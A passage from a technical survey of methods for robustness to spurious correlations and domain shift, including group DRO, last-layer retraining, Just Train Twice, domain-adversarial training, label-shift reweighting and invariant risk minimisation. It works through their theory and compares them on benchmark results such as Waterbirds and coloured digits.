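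Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, upweighting and group DRO all drove the training loss to zero and ended with the same parameters. The result also holds for very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. As the width grows, the difference between group DRO's and ERM's final predictions shrinks to zero. For linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the classifier with the widest margin between the classes, regardless of how the examples are weighted.

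A penalty on the parameters changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to prevent an almost perfect fit to the training data. With the squared loss, if the training loss ends below ε, a very wide network trained with weighted examples and a penalty gives predictions within about √ε of those from plain ERM. This matches the experience of Sagawa and colleagues, who had to raise the usual penalty at least a thousandfold. The result does not apply to subsampling, because removing examples changes the set of solutions that training can reach.

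The theorems assume a linear or very wide network trained without early stopping, so they do not fully describe the networks used in practice. In Sagawa and colleagues' tests, group DRO beat ERM on Waterbirds even when both fitted the training data almost perfectly. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping can make reweighting useful on some tasks, but point to benchmarks from real applications where it did not produce a significant gain.

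### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers extract. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks which rely on a shortcut have often learned the intended feature too, and that the problem is how the last layer weights the two. A network they trained on Waterbirds with ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they showed the same network birds on a plain grey background, it scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds.

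Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), begins with ordinary training on the full training set. They then discard the last layer and take a held-out set with group labels, keeping all the examples in its smallest group and the same number from each of the others. They fit a new last layer on this balanced set by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes many coefficients to zero. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the results. This stage is quick because the earlier layers don't change.

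DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments. These are within two points of the published scores for group DRO, except on MultiNLI, where group DRO scored three points higher.

The two methods used different information, however. DFR needs no group labels for the training set, but it trains its last layer on validation examples, which group DRO uses only to choose settings. On Waterbirds, the validation set has more than twice as many counterexamples as the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues found that DFR does considerably worse when it reuses training examples for the last layer. They also cite later work in which features from ERM were about as useful as features from group DRO. On these benchmarks, much of the benefit of group DRO may come from weighting features better when ordinary training already provides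 them.

Retraining only the last layer does not always remove a shortcut. When an object's shape and texture conflict, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies 21.4% of pictures by shape. Retraining its last layer on pictures with the natural textures removed raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

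### Inferring the groups from a first model's errors

People have to label the background of every training picture before group DRO can use it. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice* (JTT), replace those labels with the mistakes of a preliminary model. JTT first trains a network with ERM and stops early, before it can memorise the exceptions. It then adds a fixed number of copies of each training example that this network gets wrong (the error set), and trains a final network on the enlarged data with ERM. The developers choose the stopping time and the number of copies by the final network's worst-group accuracy on a validation set, so they still need group labels for that set.

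JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% with ERM to 86.7% on Waterbirds, and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Across four tasks, it closed an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO.

The method works only if the first network makes its mistakes on the counterexamples. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, put this in a formula. Let ρ be the share of training examples in which the shortcut points to the right label, and ε the share of predictions in which the first network departs from the shortcut. If these departures are equally common in all groups, the share of counterexamples in the error set is

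(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95, as on Waterbirds, and ε = 0.02, counterexamples make up 72% of the error set, compared with 5% of the training data. If ε rises to 0.1, their share falls to 32%. At ε = 0.5 it is 5%, the same as in the training data, so the error set carries no information about the groups. A network that has learned to recognise birds will mostly misclassify difficult birds, whatever their background, and one that has memorised the training set makes no errors on it. When ρ = 1, the training data contain no counterexamples.

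On Waterbirds, JTT's error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. But about half of the set was waterbirds on water, which are not counterexamples. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of waterbirds, which make up only 23% of the training pictures. Copying the waterbirds on water still helped, since worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% when Liu and colleagues removed them from the error set. When they instead replaced every example in the error set with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell only to 86.0%. Which pictures were copied from each group hardly mattered, so JTT seems to work by roughly balancing both groups and classes.

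This may be why JTT did less well against stronger baselines. In tests by Idrissi and colleagues, it averaged 74.1%, barely above carefully tuned ERM at 73.5%. Upweighting the rarer class, which needs no group labels in training, reached 76.2%. JTT also depends heavily on the validation labels. When Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. But a small labelled set can be enough, since JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 validation pictures.

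Garg and colleagues try to do without group labels even in validation. Their neural classification tree starts with one output for each class. After a round of training, it splits each class into an easy branch, for the examples the network classified correctly, and a hard branch for the rest. The network then trains again with each branch as a separate label, and the process can repeat. The developers decide when to stop splitting by looking at the lowest accuracy among the groups that the tree itself has formed. For a new picture, the branch with the highest output gives both the class and an indication of the group.

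On Waterbirds, 82.2% of the landbirds on water and 74.4% of the waterbirds on land went to the hard branches. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. Garg and colleagues note that the method fails to isolate counterexamples if the counterexamples' features are also easy to learn, so it depends on the same simplicity bias that causes the problem.

### How group DRO ranks in 2026

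Garg and colleagues also compared methods by the group labels they require. On Waterbirds, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 90.7% using group labels for every training and validation example. DFR, which used them only for the validation set, scored 92.1%. ExMap, which uses no group labels and instead clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction, scored 92.5%. On CelebA, group DRO was ahead with 89.3%, compared with 86.1% for the classification tree, the best method without group labels. On coloured digits where the colour matched the class in 99.5% of training examples, group DRO was also ahead with 78.5%, compared with 74.5% for JTT, 72.9% for the tree and zero for ERM.

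Most of these figures come from earlier papers with different amounts of tuning. ERM, for example, scores 63.3% on Waterbirds in this comparison and 85.5% in the one by Idrissi and colleagues. Since the baseline can vary by more than twenty points, differences of two or three points between methods mean little. Group DRO also does not help on every task. On photographs of skin lesions, where many of the benign examples include coloured patches, it separated malignant from benign lesions no better than ERM did.

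Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, ran the methods themselves under much harsher conditions. In eight of their nine tests, the training set had 800 pictures, with only eight from each of the rarest groups. The validation set had two pictures from each of those groups. Delzer and Bender first trained a network with ERM from random parameters, then applied each method to correct it.

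Three of the methods come from research on explaining a network's decisions. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the shortcut and removes that direction. RR-ClArC finds the same direction and penalises the network for responding to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to alter each picture slightly until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label, where it serves as an artificial counterexample.

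The table averages the test accuracies that Delzer and Bender report over the nine tests, in per cent.

| Method | Extra information | Mean over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| DFR | Group labels | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | Group labels | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | Group labels | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC | Group labels | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | Teacher's judgements | 84.1 | 63.4 |

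Group DRO beat DFR here but fell well behind the two best methods. The conditions were unfavourable to both older methods. Developers normally use group DRO from the start of training, but here it had to repair a network that in most tests had already memorised the counterexamples. DFR had no held-out data and in most tests reused 32 training pictures. The networks usually classified all 32 correctly beforehand, which left almost no loss to learn from. On pictures of ovarian follicles, where DFR had 93 pictures per group, it averaged 82.7%, compared with 79.2% for group DRO and 83.9% for CFKD.

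However, CFKD had a strong teacher. Instead of a human expert, Delzer and Bender used a network trained on a version of the data with groups of equal size, so the teacher had learned from many counterexamples that the other methods never received. CFKD's first place therefore reflects the value of a reliable teacher more than a better use of the same data. Two validation pictures per rare group are also too few to choose between models reliably, as Delzer and Bender acknowledge.

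They repeated the tests with group labels generated automatically by clustering heatmaps of the pixels behind each prediction. This procedure produced no usable labels for blond hair. On one set of tumour slides, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO fell from 75.6% with true labels to 38.6% with automatic ones, below the uncorrected network's 42.1%. Group DRO is still a strong choice when the labels are accurate and there are hundreds of counterexamples, but it no longer has a clear lead over less demanding methods.

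### Choosing the text for a language model

Group DRO has also been used to choose the mix of training data for large language models. Developers have to decide how much text to include from each of several domains, such as Wikipedia, books and web pages. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) train a small model with group DRO, treating each domain as a group, and keep only the resulting domain weights. They then resample the text in those proportions and train a much larger model on it.

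DoReMi's main experiment used a model with 280 million parameters to set the domain weights for training one with 8 billion. On The Pile, a public collection of text, the large model's average accuracy on tasks with a few worked examples was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the collection's default proportions. It matched the default model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps, and predicted text better in every domain, including those given less weight. On the GLaM dataset, DoReMi's weights worked as well as weights tuned on the downstream tasks, although DoReMi used no information about those tasks.

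These results fit Słowik and Bottou's view that group DRO is, in practice, a way to find a good mixture of the training data. The theorems of Zhai and colleagues do not rule this out, because a language model cannot predict every next word, so its training loss stays well above zero and the weights can continue to affect what it learns. But the groups in DoReMi are sources of text, not combinations of a label and a shortcut, so its success is not evidence that group DRO can separate an intended feature from a shortcut that fits the data equally well.

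## Domain-adversarial training on digits from a new source

Domain-adversarial training (DANN) needs no group labels, but uses unlabelled target images to learn a representation in which source and target are hard to tell apart. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) found that this raised target accuracy by 4 to 24 percentage points on four tasks with digits and traffic signs. It did not improve accuracy on house numbers when the network was trained on handwritten digits. Later work showed that making two domains look alike in the representation does not guarantee accuracy on the target, and can make high accuracy impossible when the classes occur in different proportions in the two domains.

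### Three parts and a reversed gradient

The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns a picture x into a list of numbers z, its representation. A label classifier predicts the digit from z, and a domain classifier predicts from the same z whether the picture came from the source or the target. Developers know which collection each picture came from, so nobody has to add the domain labels by hand. The domain classifier is not used after training.

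Write θ_f, θ_y and θ_d for the parameters of the feature extractor, label classifier and domain classifier. L_y is the average label loss on source pictures. L_d is the domain classifier's average loss on source pictures plus its average loss on target pictures. The objective is

min over θ_f, θ_y of max over θ_d of [ L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ L_d(θ_f, θ_d) ]

Because L_d has a minus sign, maximising over θ_d makes the domain classifier as accurate as possible. Minimising over θ_f lowers the label loss and raises the domain classifier's loss, and λ sets the balance between the two.

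Networks normally learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to find its gradient, the rate at which the loss would change with each parameter. Ganin and colleagues insert a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. The domain classifier therefore learns in the ordinary way, while the feature extractor takes the opposite step:

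θ_f ← θ_f − μ ( ∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f )

where μ is the step size. Suppose that raising one parameter of the feature extractor would increase the label loss at a rate of 0.2 and the domain loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the update raises the parameter. It accepts a slightly higher label loss in return for domains that are harder to separate. Without the reversal the gradient would be 0.7, and the update would lower the parameter and make the domains easier to tell apart.

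Early in training the domain classifier gives a noisy signal, so Ganin and colleagues start λ at 0 and raise it towards 1. It reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through. Each batch contains 64 pictures from the source and 64 from the target.

### Where transfer worked, and where it failed

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits on a plain background. Ganin and colleagues made a target from it, called MNIST-M, by blending the digits into patches of colour photographs. People can still read these digits easily, but a network trained on MNIST has had no training on varied backgrounds. SVHN contains digits cropped from street-level photographs of house numbers. Two further sources were synthetic, one with about 500,000 pictures of numbers in computer fonts and the other with 100,000 simulated traffic signs of 43 kinds. The table gives percentage accuracy on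 the target. The last column is for networks trained with target labels, which DANN does not use.

| Source | Target | Source only | DANN | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST-M | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 |
| Synthetic numbers | SVHN | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| SVHN | MNIST | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 |
| Synthetic signs | Real signs | 79.0 | 88.7 | 99.8 |

DANN closed two fifths to four fifths of the accuracy gap between training on the source alone and training with target labels. The remaining gap was smallest on house numbers, where the synthetic source images already varied in position, colour and blur much as the target images did.

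In the other direction, from MNIST to SVHN, a network trained on the source alone reached about 25% accuracy, and DANN did not improve on that. Ganin and colleagues think the reason is what a network learns from each source. When they fed both datasets to a network trained only on MNIST, its representations of the two formed clearly separate clusters. The representations overlapped much more in a network trained on the more diverse SVHN images. DANN seems to work best when ordinary training already brings the domains fairly close together.

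### The bound behind the method

The design of DANN follows from a theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues that limits a classifier's error on the target. Let R_S(h) and R_T(h) be the shares of source and target examples that a classifier h gets wrong. Leaving aside terms for the finite size of the samples, the version in Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, amounts to

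R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + D + J

D measures the distance between the domains. Any two classifiers disagree on some share of the source examples and some share of the target examples, and D is the largest difference between those two shares across all pairs of classifiers. J is the best joint error, the smallest value of R_S + R_T that any single classifier can reach.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier whose source and target errors sum to J. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so R_T(h) is at most R_T(h*) plus their disagreement on the target. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most D. Wherever they disagree on the source, at least one is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most R_S(h) + R_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

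DANN lowers the source error through the label loss and the distance D through the domain classifier. If the best domain classifier misclassifies a fraction e of an even mix of source and target pictures, D is at most 1 − 2e, provided that the domain classifier can represent every pattern of disagreement between two label classifiers. An error of 30% limits D to 0.4, and an error of 50%, which is chance level, limits it to zero.

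Training does not control J, because measuring it requires target labels. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, an earlier account of the method, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) treat J as a constant that does not depend on the classifier. This is correct for a fixed representation, but DANN changes the representation, and J can grow as it does. Ganin and Lempitsky also assume covariate shift, meaning that the two domains contain different mixes of inputs but the same input would have the same label in both. A feature extractor can break this assumption by giving the same representation to a source picture and a target picture with different labels.

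### Perfect alignment with the wrong labels

Zhao and colleagues show how badly this can go with an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2 and 0 below it. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2 and 0 above it. A classifier that answers 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, makes no errors in either domain, so J is zero on the original inputs.

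If the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier can do better than chance. But the source input −0.2, which has label 1, and the target input 1.8, which has label 0, now share the representation 0.8. The labels conflict in the same way at every point between 0 and 1 except the boundary at 1/2, so any prediction at those points is right in one domain and wrong in the other. A classifier's source and target errors therefore always sum to 1, and one that makes no errors on the source has a target error of 1.

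The bound still holds because J has risen from 0 to 1, but it now allows any target error. Reflecting the target interval instead of shifting it would align the domains equally well and keep the labels consistent, but the DANN objective does not favour either alignment.

The usual checks that don't need target labels would miss the error. For their smaller experiments, Ganin and colleagues chose settings by reverse validation. They labelled the target data with the trained model, used those labels to train a second model to adapt back to the source, and tested it on held-out source labels. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the first model labels every target input wrongly. If the second model uses the same alignment, it reverses the mistake and scores perfectly on the source.

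The example shows that alignment and low source error do not guarantee low target error, but it does not show that training would produce a harmful alignment when a good one is available. In a small test by Ganin and colleagues, the source was two interlocking half-moons of points, one for each class, and the target was the same shape rotated by 35 degrees. DANN classified every point in both domains correctly, while an ordinary network of the same size made errors on the target. When the shift is this small, the alignment that is easiest to learn may well be the right one.

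### When the classes occur in different proportions

In the one-dimensional example, half of each domain has label 1. Label shift, a difference in this proportion between domains, causes another problem that choosing a better alignment cannot solve.

Suppose that positives make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target. If the representation has exactly the same distribution in both domains, so do the predictions, because the label classifier receives only the representation. A classifier with no source error predicts "positive" for 50% of the source, and therefore for 50% of the target. Since 90% of the target is positive, it mislabels at least 40% of the target examples. More generally, if the source error is a, at most 50% + a of the predictions are positive, so the target error is at least 40% − a and the two errors sum to at least 40%.

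Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind:

R_S(h) + R_T(h) ≥ ½ [ d(labels) − d(representations) ]²

Here d(labels) is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the label proportions of the two domains, and d(representations) is the same distance between their distributions of z. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The bound applies when d(labels) is at least as large as d(representations). As training aligns the representations, d(representations) shrinks and the minimum joint error grows.

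The formula gives a loose lower bound on the joint error. For proportions of 50% and 90%, the bound is only about 7%, while direct counting gives 40%. Zhao and colleagues point out that it gives zero for their one-dimensional example, where the true joint error is 100%. The formula is useful because it covers every method that feeds an aligned representation to a shared classifier, including those with separate feature extractors for the source and the target.

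They looked for the effect by training DANN to transfer between MNIST, SVHN and USPS, a collection of digits from postal envelopes. The digits occur with different frequencies in the three collections. On all four transfers, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while training accuracy on the source kept rising. That fits the lower bound, but ordinary overfitting to the source could produce the same curve. Ganin and colleagues saw a slight decline late in training on photographs of office objects. The decline was much larger with the domain classifier switched off, so alignment was limiting it in that case rather than causing it.

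### Reweighting the classes before aligning them

One reply is to correct the proportions first. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, give each source example a weight that depends on its class y:

w_y = (share of class y in the target) / (share of class y in the source)

In the example above, each positive in the source gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each negative gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The reweighted source is then 90% positive, like the target, so aligning the two no longer forces errors.

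The target shares are unknown, but they can be worked out from the classifier's own mistakes. Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of the positives and 80% of the negatives in the source. Of all source examples, 45% are then positives it calls positive, and 10% are negatives it calls positive. If it calls 83% of the target positive, the weights have to satisfy

0.45 w₊ + 0.10 w₋ = 0.83

The negative predictions give a second equation, 0.05 w₊ + 0.40 w₋ = 0.17. Solving the two equations gives w₊ = 1.8 and w₋ = 0.2 without any target labels. With real samples the exact solution can be unstable, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues choose the non-negative weights that come closest to satisfying the equations. They added the weights to DANN and two related methods, and report large improvements when the class proportions differed strongly.

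The calculation assumes generalised label shift, meaning that within each class the representation has the same distribution in the source and the target. Under that assumption, the sum of the source and target errors is provably at most twice the highest error rate in any source class. But whether the assumption holds depends on the target labels. In Zhao and colleagues' one-dimensional example, a classifier that makes no errors on the source assigns label 1 to half of the target and label 0 to the other half, so both weights come out as 1. These weights are correct because the class proportions are the same in the source and the target, yet every target prediction is wrong.

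Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that, under label shift, no representation can match the domains both overall and class by class unless it loses information that separates the classes. If positives look the same in both domains and so do negatives, a domain with 50% positives must look different overall from one with 90%, unless positives also look like negatives. Methods that pursue both kinds of match therefore have conflicting objectives.

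They also prove that no change of representation can remove label shift, because it leaves the label proportions unchanged. Some correction to the labels, such as reweighting, is always necessary to make the source error an unbiased estimate of the target error. This matters less if the representation matches the domains class by class and keeps the classes apart, because some classifier is then perfect in both domains whatever their label proportions. Matching class by class and using the correct weights always makes the two errors equal.

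To measure how much each correction contributes, Luo and Ren removed some of the source examples from about half the classes in an object-recognition task. The table gives target accuracy in per cent.

| Examples kept in the reduced classes | Overall alignment | Reweighting only | Class-by-class alignment | Class-by-class alignment and reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.3 | 56.8 | 65.4 | 66.5 |
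| 50% | 58.5 | 58.1 | 70.6 | 72.5 |
| 90% | 58.6 | 57.8 | 71.4 | 72.8 |

Overall alignment scored only 3.3 points lower when the label shift was more severe. Class-by-class alignment scored 10 to 13 points higher than overall alignment at every level of shift, and reweighting added another 1 to 2 points. On this task, aligning examples of one class with those of another therefore did much more harm than unequal class proportions.

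Class-by-class alignment requires a class label for each target picture, and Luo and Ren use the model's own predictions as these labels. This works when most of the predictions are right. In the one-dimensional example they are all wrong, but the classes would still appear to match perfectly.

### Alignment when the source contains a shortcut

The digit tasks change the whole appearance of the pictures. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, January 2026) tested alignment on Waterbirds, CelebA and a version of MNIST with red and green digits, which all have a known shortcut. Each benchmark has four groups. Three formed the labelled source, and the fourth was the unlabelled target. On Waterbirds, the target was the smallest group, waterbirds on land.

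More than one rule fits the source data in this split perfectly. Every bird on land is now a landbird, so a network can either recognise waterbirds on any background or predict "waterbird" only when the image contains both a waterbird and water. A classifier that uses only the background makes some errors, because the source still contains 184 landbirds on water.

The table gives accuracy on the target group in per cent. CDAN is a variant of DANN whose domain classifier also uses the predicted label. CORAL matches the variances and correlations of the features across domains. MCD trains two classifiers to disagree on target pictures, then changes the features so that the classifiers agree again.

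| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.4 | 35.5 | 0.9 |
| DANN | 35.8 | 23.5 | 0.9 |
| CDAN | 46.2 | 24.6 | 1.2 |
| CORAL | 50.9 | 31.7 | 1.7 |
| MCD | 59.0 | 30.7 | 1.9 |
| Group DRO, source groups only | 61.4 | 63.0 | 3.4 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 87.3 | 85.0 | 7.5 |
| Group DRO with labelled target | 90.6 | 89.3 | 73.1 |

Kim and colleagues tested nine adaptation methods. All nine did worse than ERM on CelebA, and five did worse on Waterbirds. None got more than 5% of the coloured digits right. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that alignment often matches the shortcut feature, such as the background, instead of the intended one.

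The experiment cannot separate that explanation from label shift. Label shift is as strong as possible here because each target group contains only one class. Waterbirds make up 22% of the source birds and all of the target birds. By the counting argument, an exactly invariant representation with no source error would get 22% of the target right, whichever feature it used. DANN's 35.8% lies between 22% and ERM's 48.4%, as expected from partial alignment.

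Reweighting would not fully fix this either. The ERM network classifies 48% of the target birds as waterbirds, so if it makes almost no errors on the source, the estimated weights would correspond to a target with 48% waterbirds instead of 100%. The network represents waterbirds on land differently from the waterbirds it was trained on, which violates the assumption of generalised label shift.

The small number of target pictures may also have hurt accuracy. In a separate test on ordinary digits, with USPS as the source and MNIST as the target, DANN raised accuracy from 60.4% to 74.8% when it had 100 unlabelled target pictures per digit, but lowered it to 51.1% when it had ten. A shortage of target pictures is a less likely explanation on CelebA, where the methods had 1,387.

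Lee, Yao and Finn attribute the failure of such methods to learning only one function. DANN trained on pictures from the group it later misclassified, so its failure cannot come from a lack of unlabelled target data. But the failure does not establish their cause either, because label shift would make exact alignment fail even if the source data fitted only one explanation. Adding the 56 target pictures with their labels to the training data raised group DRO's score on Waterbirds from 61.4% to 90.6%.

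### A worst-case objective on target pictures

Kim and colleagues' own method does not align the domains. It combines a worst-case objective, like that of group DRO, with the unlabelled target pictures. They designed it for several labelled sources, and imitate these when there is only one. First they train a network on the whole source and keep its feature extractor. Next they draw ten random samples from the source, each a fifth of its size, and fit a simple classifier to the features of each sample. For a target picture x, classifier k gives a set of class probabilities p_k(x), and a weighted average of these serves as a provisional label:

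y(x) = β₁p₁(x) + β₂p₂(x) + … + β₁₀p₁₀(x)

A final classifier with parameters θ then learns from the target pictures by solving

min over θ of max over β of the average over x of [ max over z′ of ℓ(f_θ(z′), y(x)) ]

The weights β must stay within a distance ε₂ of equal weights, and the altered representation z′ within a distance ε₁ of the true one. Maximising over β guards against trusting the wrong source classifier, and maximising over z′ guards against having too few target pictures. Training alternates between the three steps and updates β with the same exponential rule group DRO uses for its group weights.

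For a single picture, the ten classifiers might give probabilities of "waterbird" between 0.3 and 0.8. If the final classifier gives 0.2, the loss is highest when the weight is on the classifiers near 0.8, so training raises the final classifier's probability. If it gives 0.9, the loss is highest when the weight is on those near 0.3, so training lowers that probability. When β can vary and z′ is fixed, a probability of 0.5 minimises the worst-case loss. The objective makes the final classifier less confident where the source classifiers disagree, but it does not identify which of them is right.

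Both scores, 87.3% and 85.0%, are far above those of every other method trained without target labels. However, a classifier that called every picture a waterbird would score 100% on this Waterbirds target, and the comparison leaves out accuracy on the other three groups. Kim and colleagues also used a few labelled target pictures to choose every method's settings, which favours settings that predict the target's only class more often. When they tuned their own method without target labels, it still reached 83.3% on Waterbirds and 76.0% on CelebA.

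The ordinary digit tasks provide better evidence, because their targets include all ten classes. With 100 unlabelled target pictures per digit, the method reached 92.0% from SVHN to MNIST, compared with 66.0% for DANN and 59.6% for ERM. With ten pictures per digit, it still reached 87.0%.

On the coloured digits it scored only 7.5%. Every green digit in the source was a one, and the target consisted of green zeros. The method's ten classifiers share one feature extractor and learn from random samples of the same source, so they probably all treat green as a sign of a one, in which case no weighted average of them would label a green zero correctly.

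## Invariance across several training environments: coloured digits and DomainBed

Kim and colleagues drew all their samples of coloured digits from one source. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead uses several training environments, also called domains, and rejects features whose link to the label changes between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that this can work on digits with a misleading colour. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) then reported that none of nine methods, tuned equally on seven image benchmarks, did clearly better than ordinary training (ERM). Later critics argue that most benchmarks of this kind cannot show whether a model relies on a shortcut.

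### A colour that predicts better than the shape

Arjovsky and colleagues labelled MNIST digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1. They flipped a random 25% of these labels, so even a classifier that recognises every digit gets only 75% of the labels right. They then coloured pictures with label 1 red and pictures with label 0 green, but swapped the colour in a random 20% of pictures in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Colour therefore gives the right label 80% and 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the test.

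The table gives accuracy in per cent. The greyscale network is an oracle because its developers already knew that colour was the shortcut and removed it.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale pictures | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible shape classifier | 75 | 75 |

IRM's accuracy was 17 points lower than ERM's in training and 50 points higher in the test. ERM worked as intended, since colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training data. In the terms of D'Amour and colleagues, this is a structural failure and not underspecification, because the two predictors do not fit the training data equally well. The shape classifier has an error of 25%, compared with 15% for colour.

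### The IRM objective and its penalty

Let Φ be a representation that turns a picture into features, w a classifier that uses those features, and R_e the average loss in environment e. IRM looks for

min over Φ and w of Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)

on the condition that, in every training environment, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w. A representation that contains only colour breaks this condition. The best classifier would give a red picture an 80% chance of having label 1 in one environment and a 90% chance in the other.

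The condition puts one optimisation problem inside another, which makes it hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a practical version called IRMv1. It treats Φ as the whole network and multiplies its output by a dummy number w, fixed at 1:

min over Φ of Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λg_e² ]

Here g_e is the derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w at w = 1. If g_e is not zero, scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would lower the loss in environment e, so the network is not optimal there. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

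A classifier that uses only colour, with confidence equal to colour's average accuracy over the two environments (85%), outputs ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 for red and −1.73 for green. With the logistic loss, the derivative is 1.73 × (0.85 − a), where a is the share of examples in an environment that colour classifies correctly. The derivative is 0.087 where colour is right 80% of the time and the classifier is overconfident, and −0.087 where colour is right 90% of the time and the classifier is underconfident. These derivatives cancel in pooled data, so ERM would not change the classifier's confidence. Their squares add up to 0.015.

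A shape classifier with 75% confidence has a derivative of zero in both environments. Its total loss is higher than this colour classifier's, at 1.125 compared with 0.845, but its IRMv1 objective is lower once λ exceeds about 19.

Group DRO would keep the colour classifier if it treated each environment as a group, because that classifier's worst error is 20%, while the shape classifier's error is 25% in every environment. Reweighting the two environments doesn't change this, because colour predicts the label correctly at least 80% of the time in any mixture of them. Group DRO did well on coloured digits in the comparison by Garg and colleagues because the groups there combined label and colour, which let it give extra weight to pictures whose colour predicts the wrong label. Matching the overall distribution of features, as domain-adversarial training (DANN) does, would not stop the model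 from relying on colour either, since about half the pictures are red in every environment.

### Correlations that escape the penalty

Suppose colour had been right 90% of the time in both training environments. A colour classifier with 90% confidence would have a derivative of zero in both and a lower loss than the shape classifier, so IRM would select it at any λ. Splitting one dataset at random has the same effect, because the two halves follow the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues complain that researchers often destroy useful differences by shuffling. The makers of MNIST, for example, carefully mixed digits from different writers, although the differences between writers could have helped identify stable features.

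*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes a less successful trial of IRM with coloured digits. Each label had two colours, in a ratio of 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM, while a network given greyscale images solved the task. If the two labels had no colour in common, colour identified the label in both environments, so the IRM penalty did not discourage relying on it.

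A near-perfect fit to the training data weakens group DRO and can also make the IRM penalty vanish, because the loss in each environment is then close to zero and so is its derivative. Such a fit is difficult on the coloured digits because the model would have to memorise the flipped labels. If colour and shape both predicted every label correctly, a model could fit the data perfectly with either feature, and the IRM penalty would not distinguish between them. Arjovsky and colleagues recommend ERM when some predictor makes no errors in any environment, though they expect ERM to need data from many environments. IRM's success on the noisy digits therefore does not count against Lee, Yao and Finn's argument about data that fit several explanations.

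### How many environments IRM needs

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out when the IRM objective has the right solution. In their model the label y is 1 or −1. The invariant features follow a normal distribution with mean yμ_c, where μ_c is the same in every environment. The shortcut features have mean yμ_e, where μ_e changes with the environment. The learner receives some function of all these features. It has unlimited data from each environment, so a shortage of examples cannot explain a failure.

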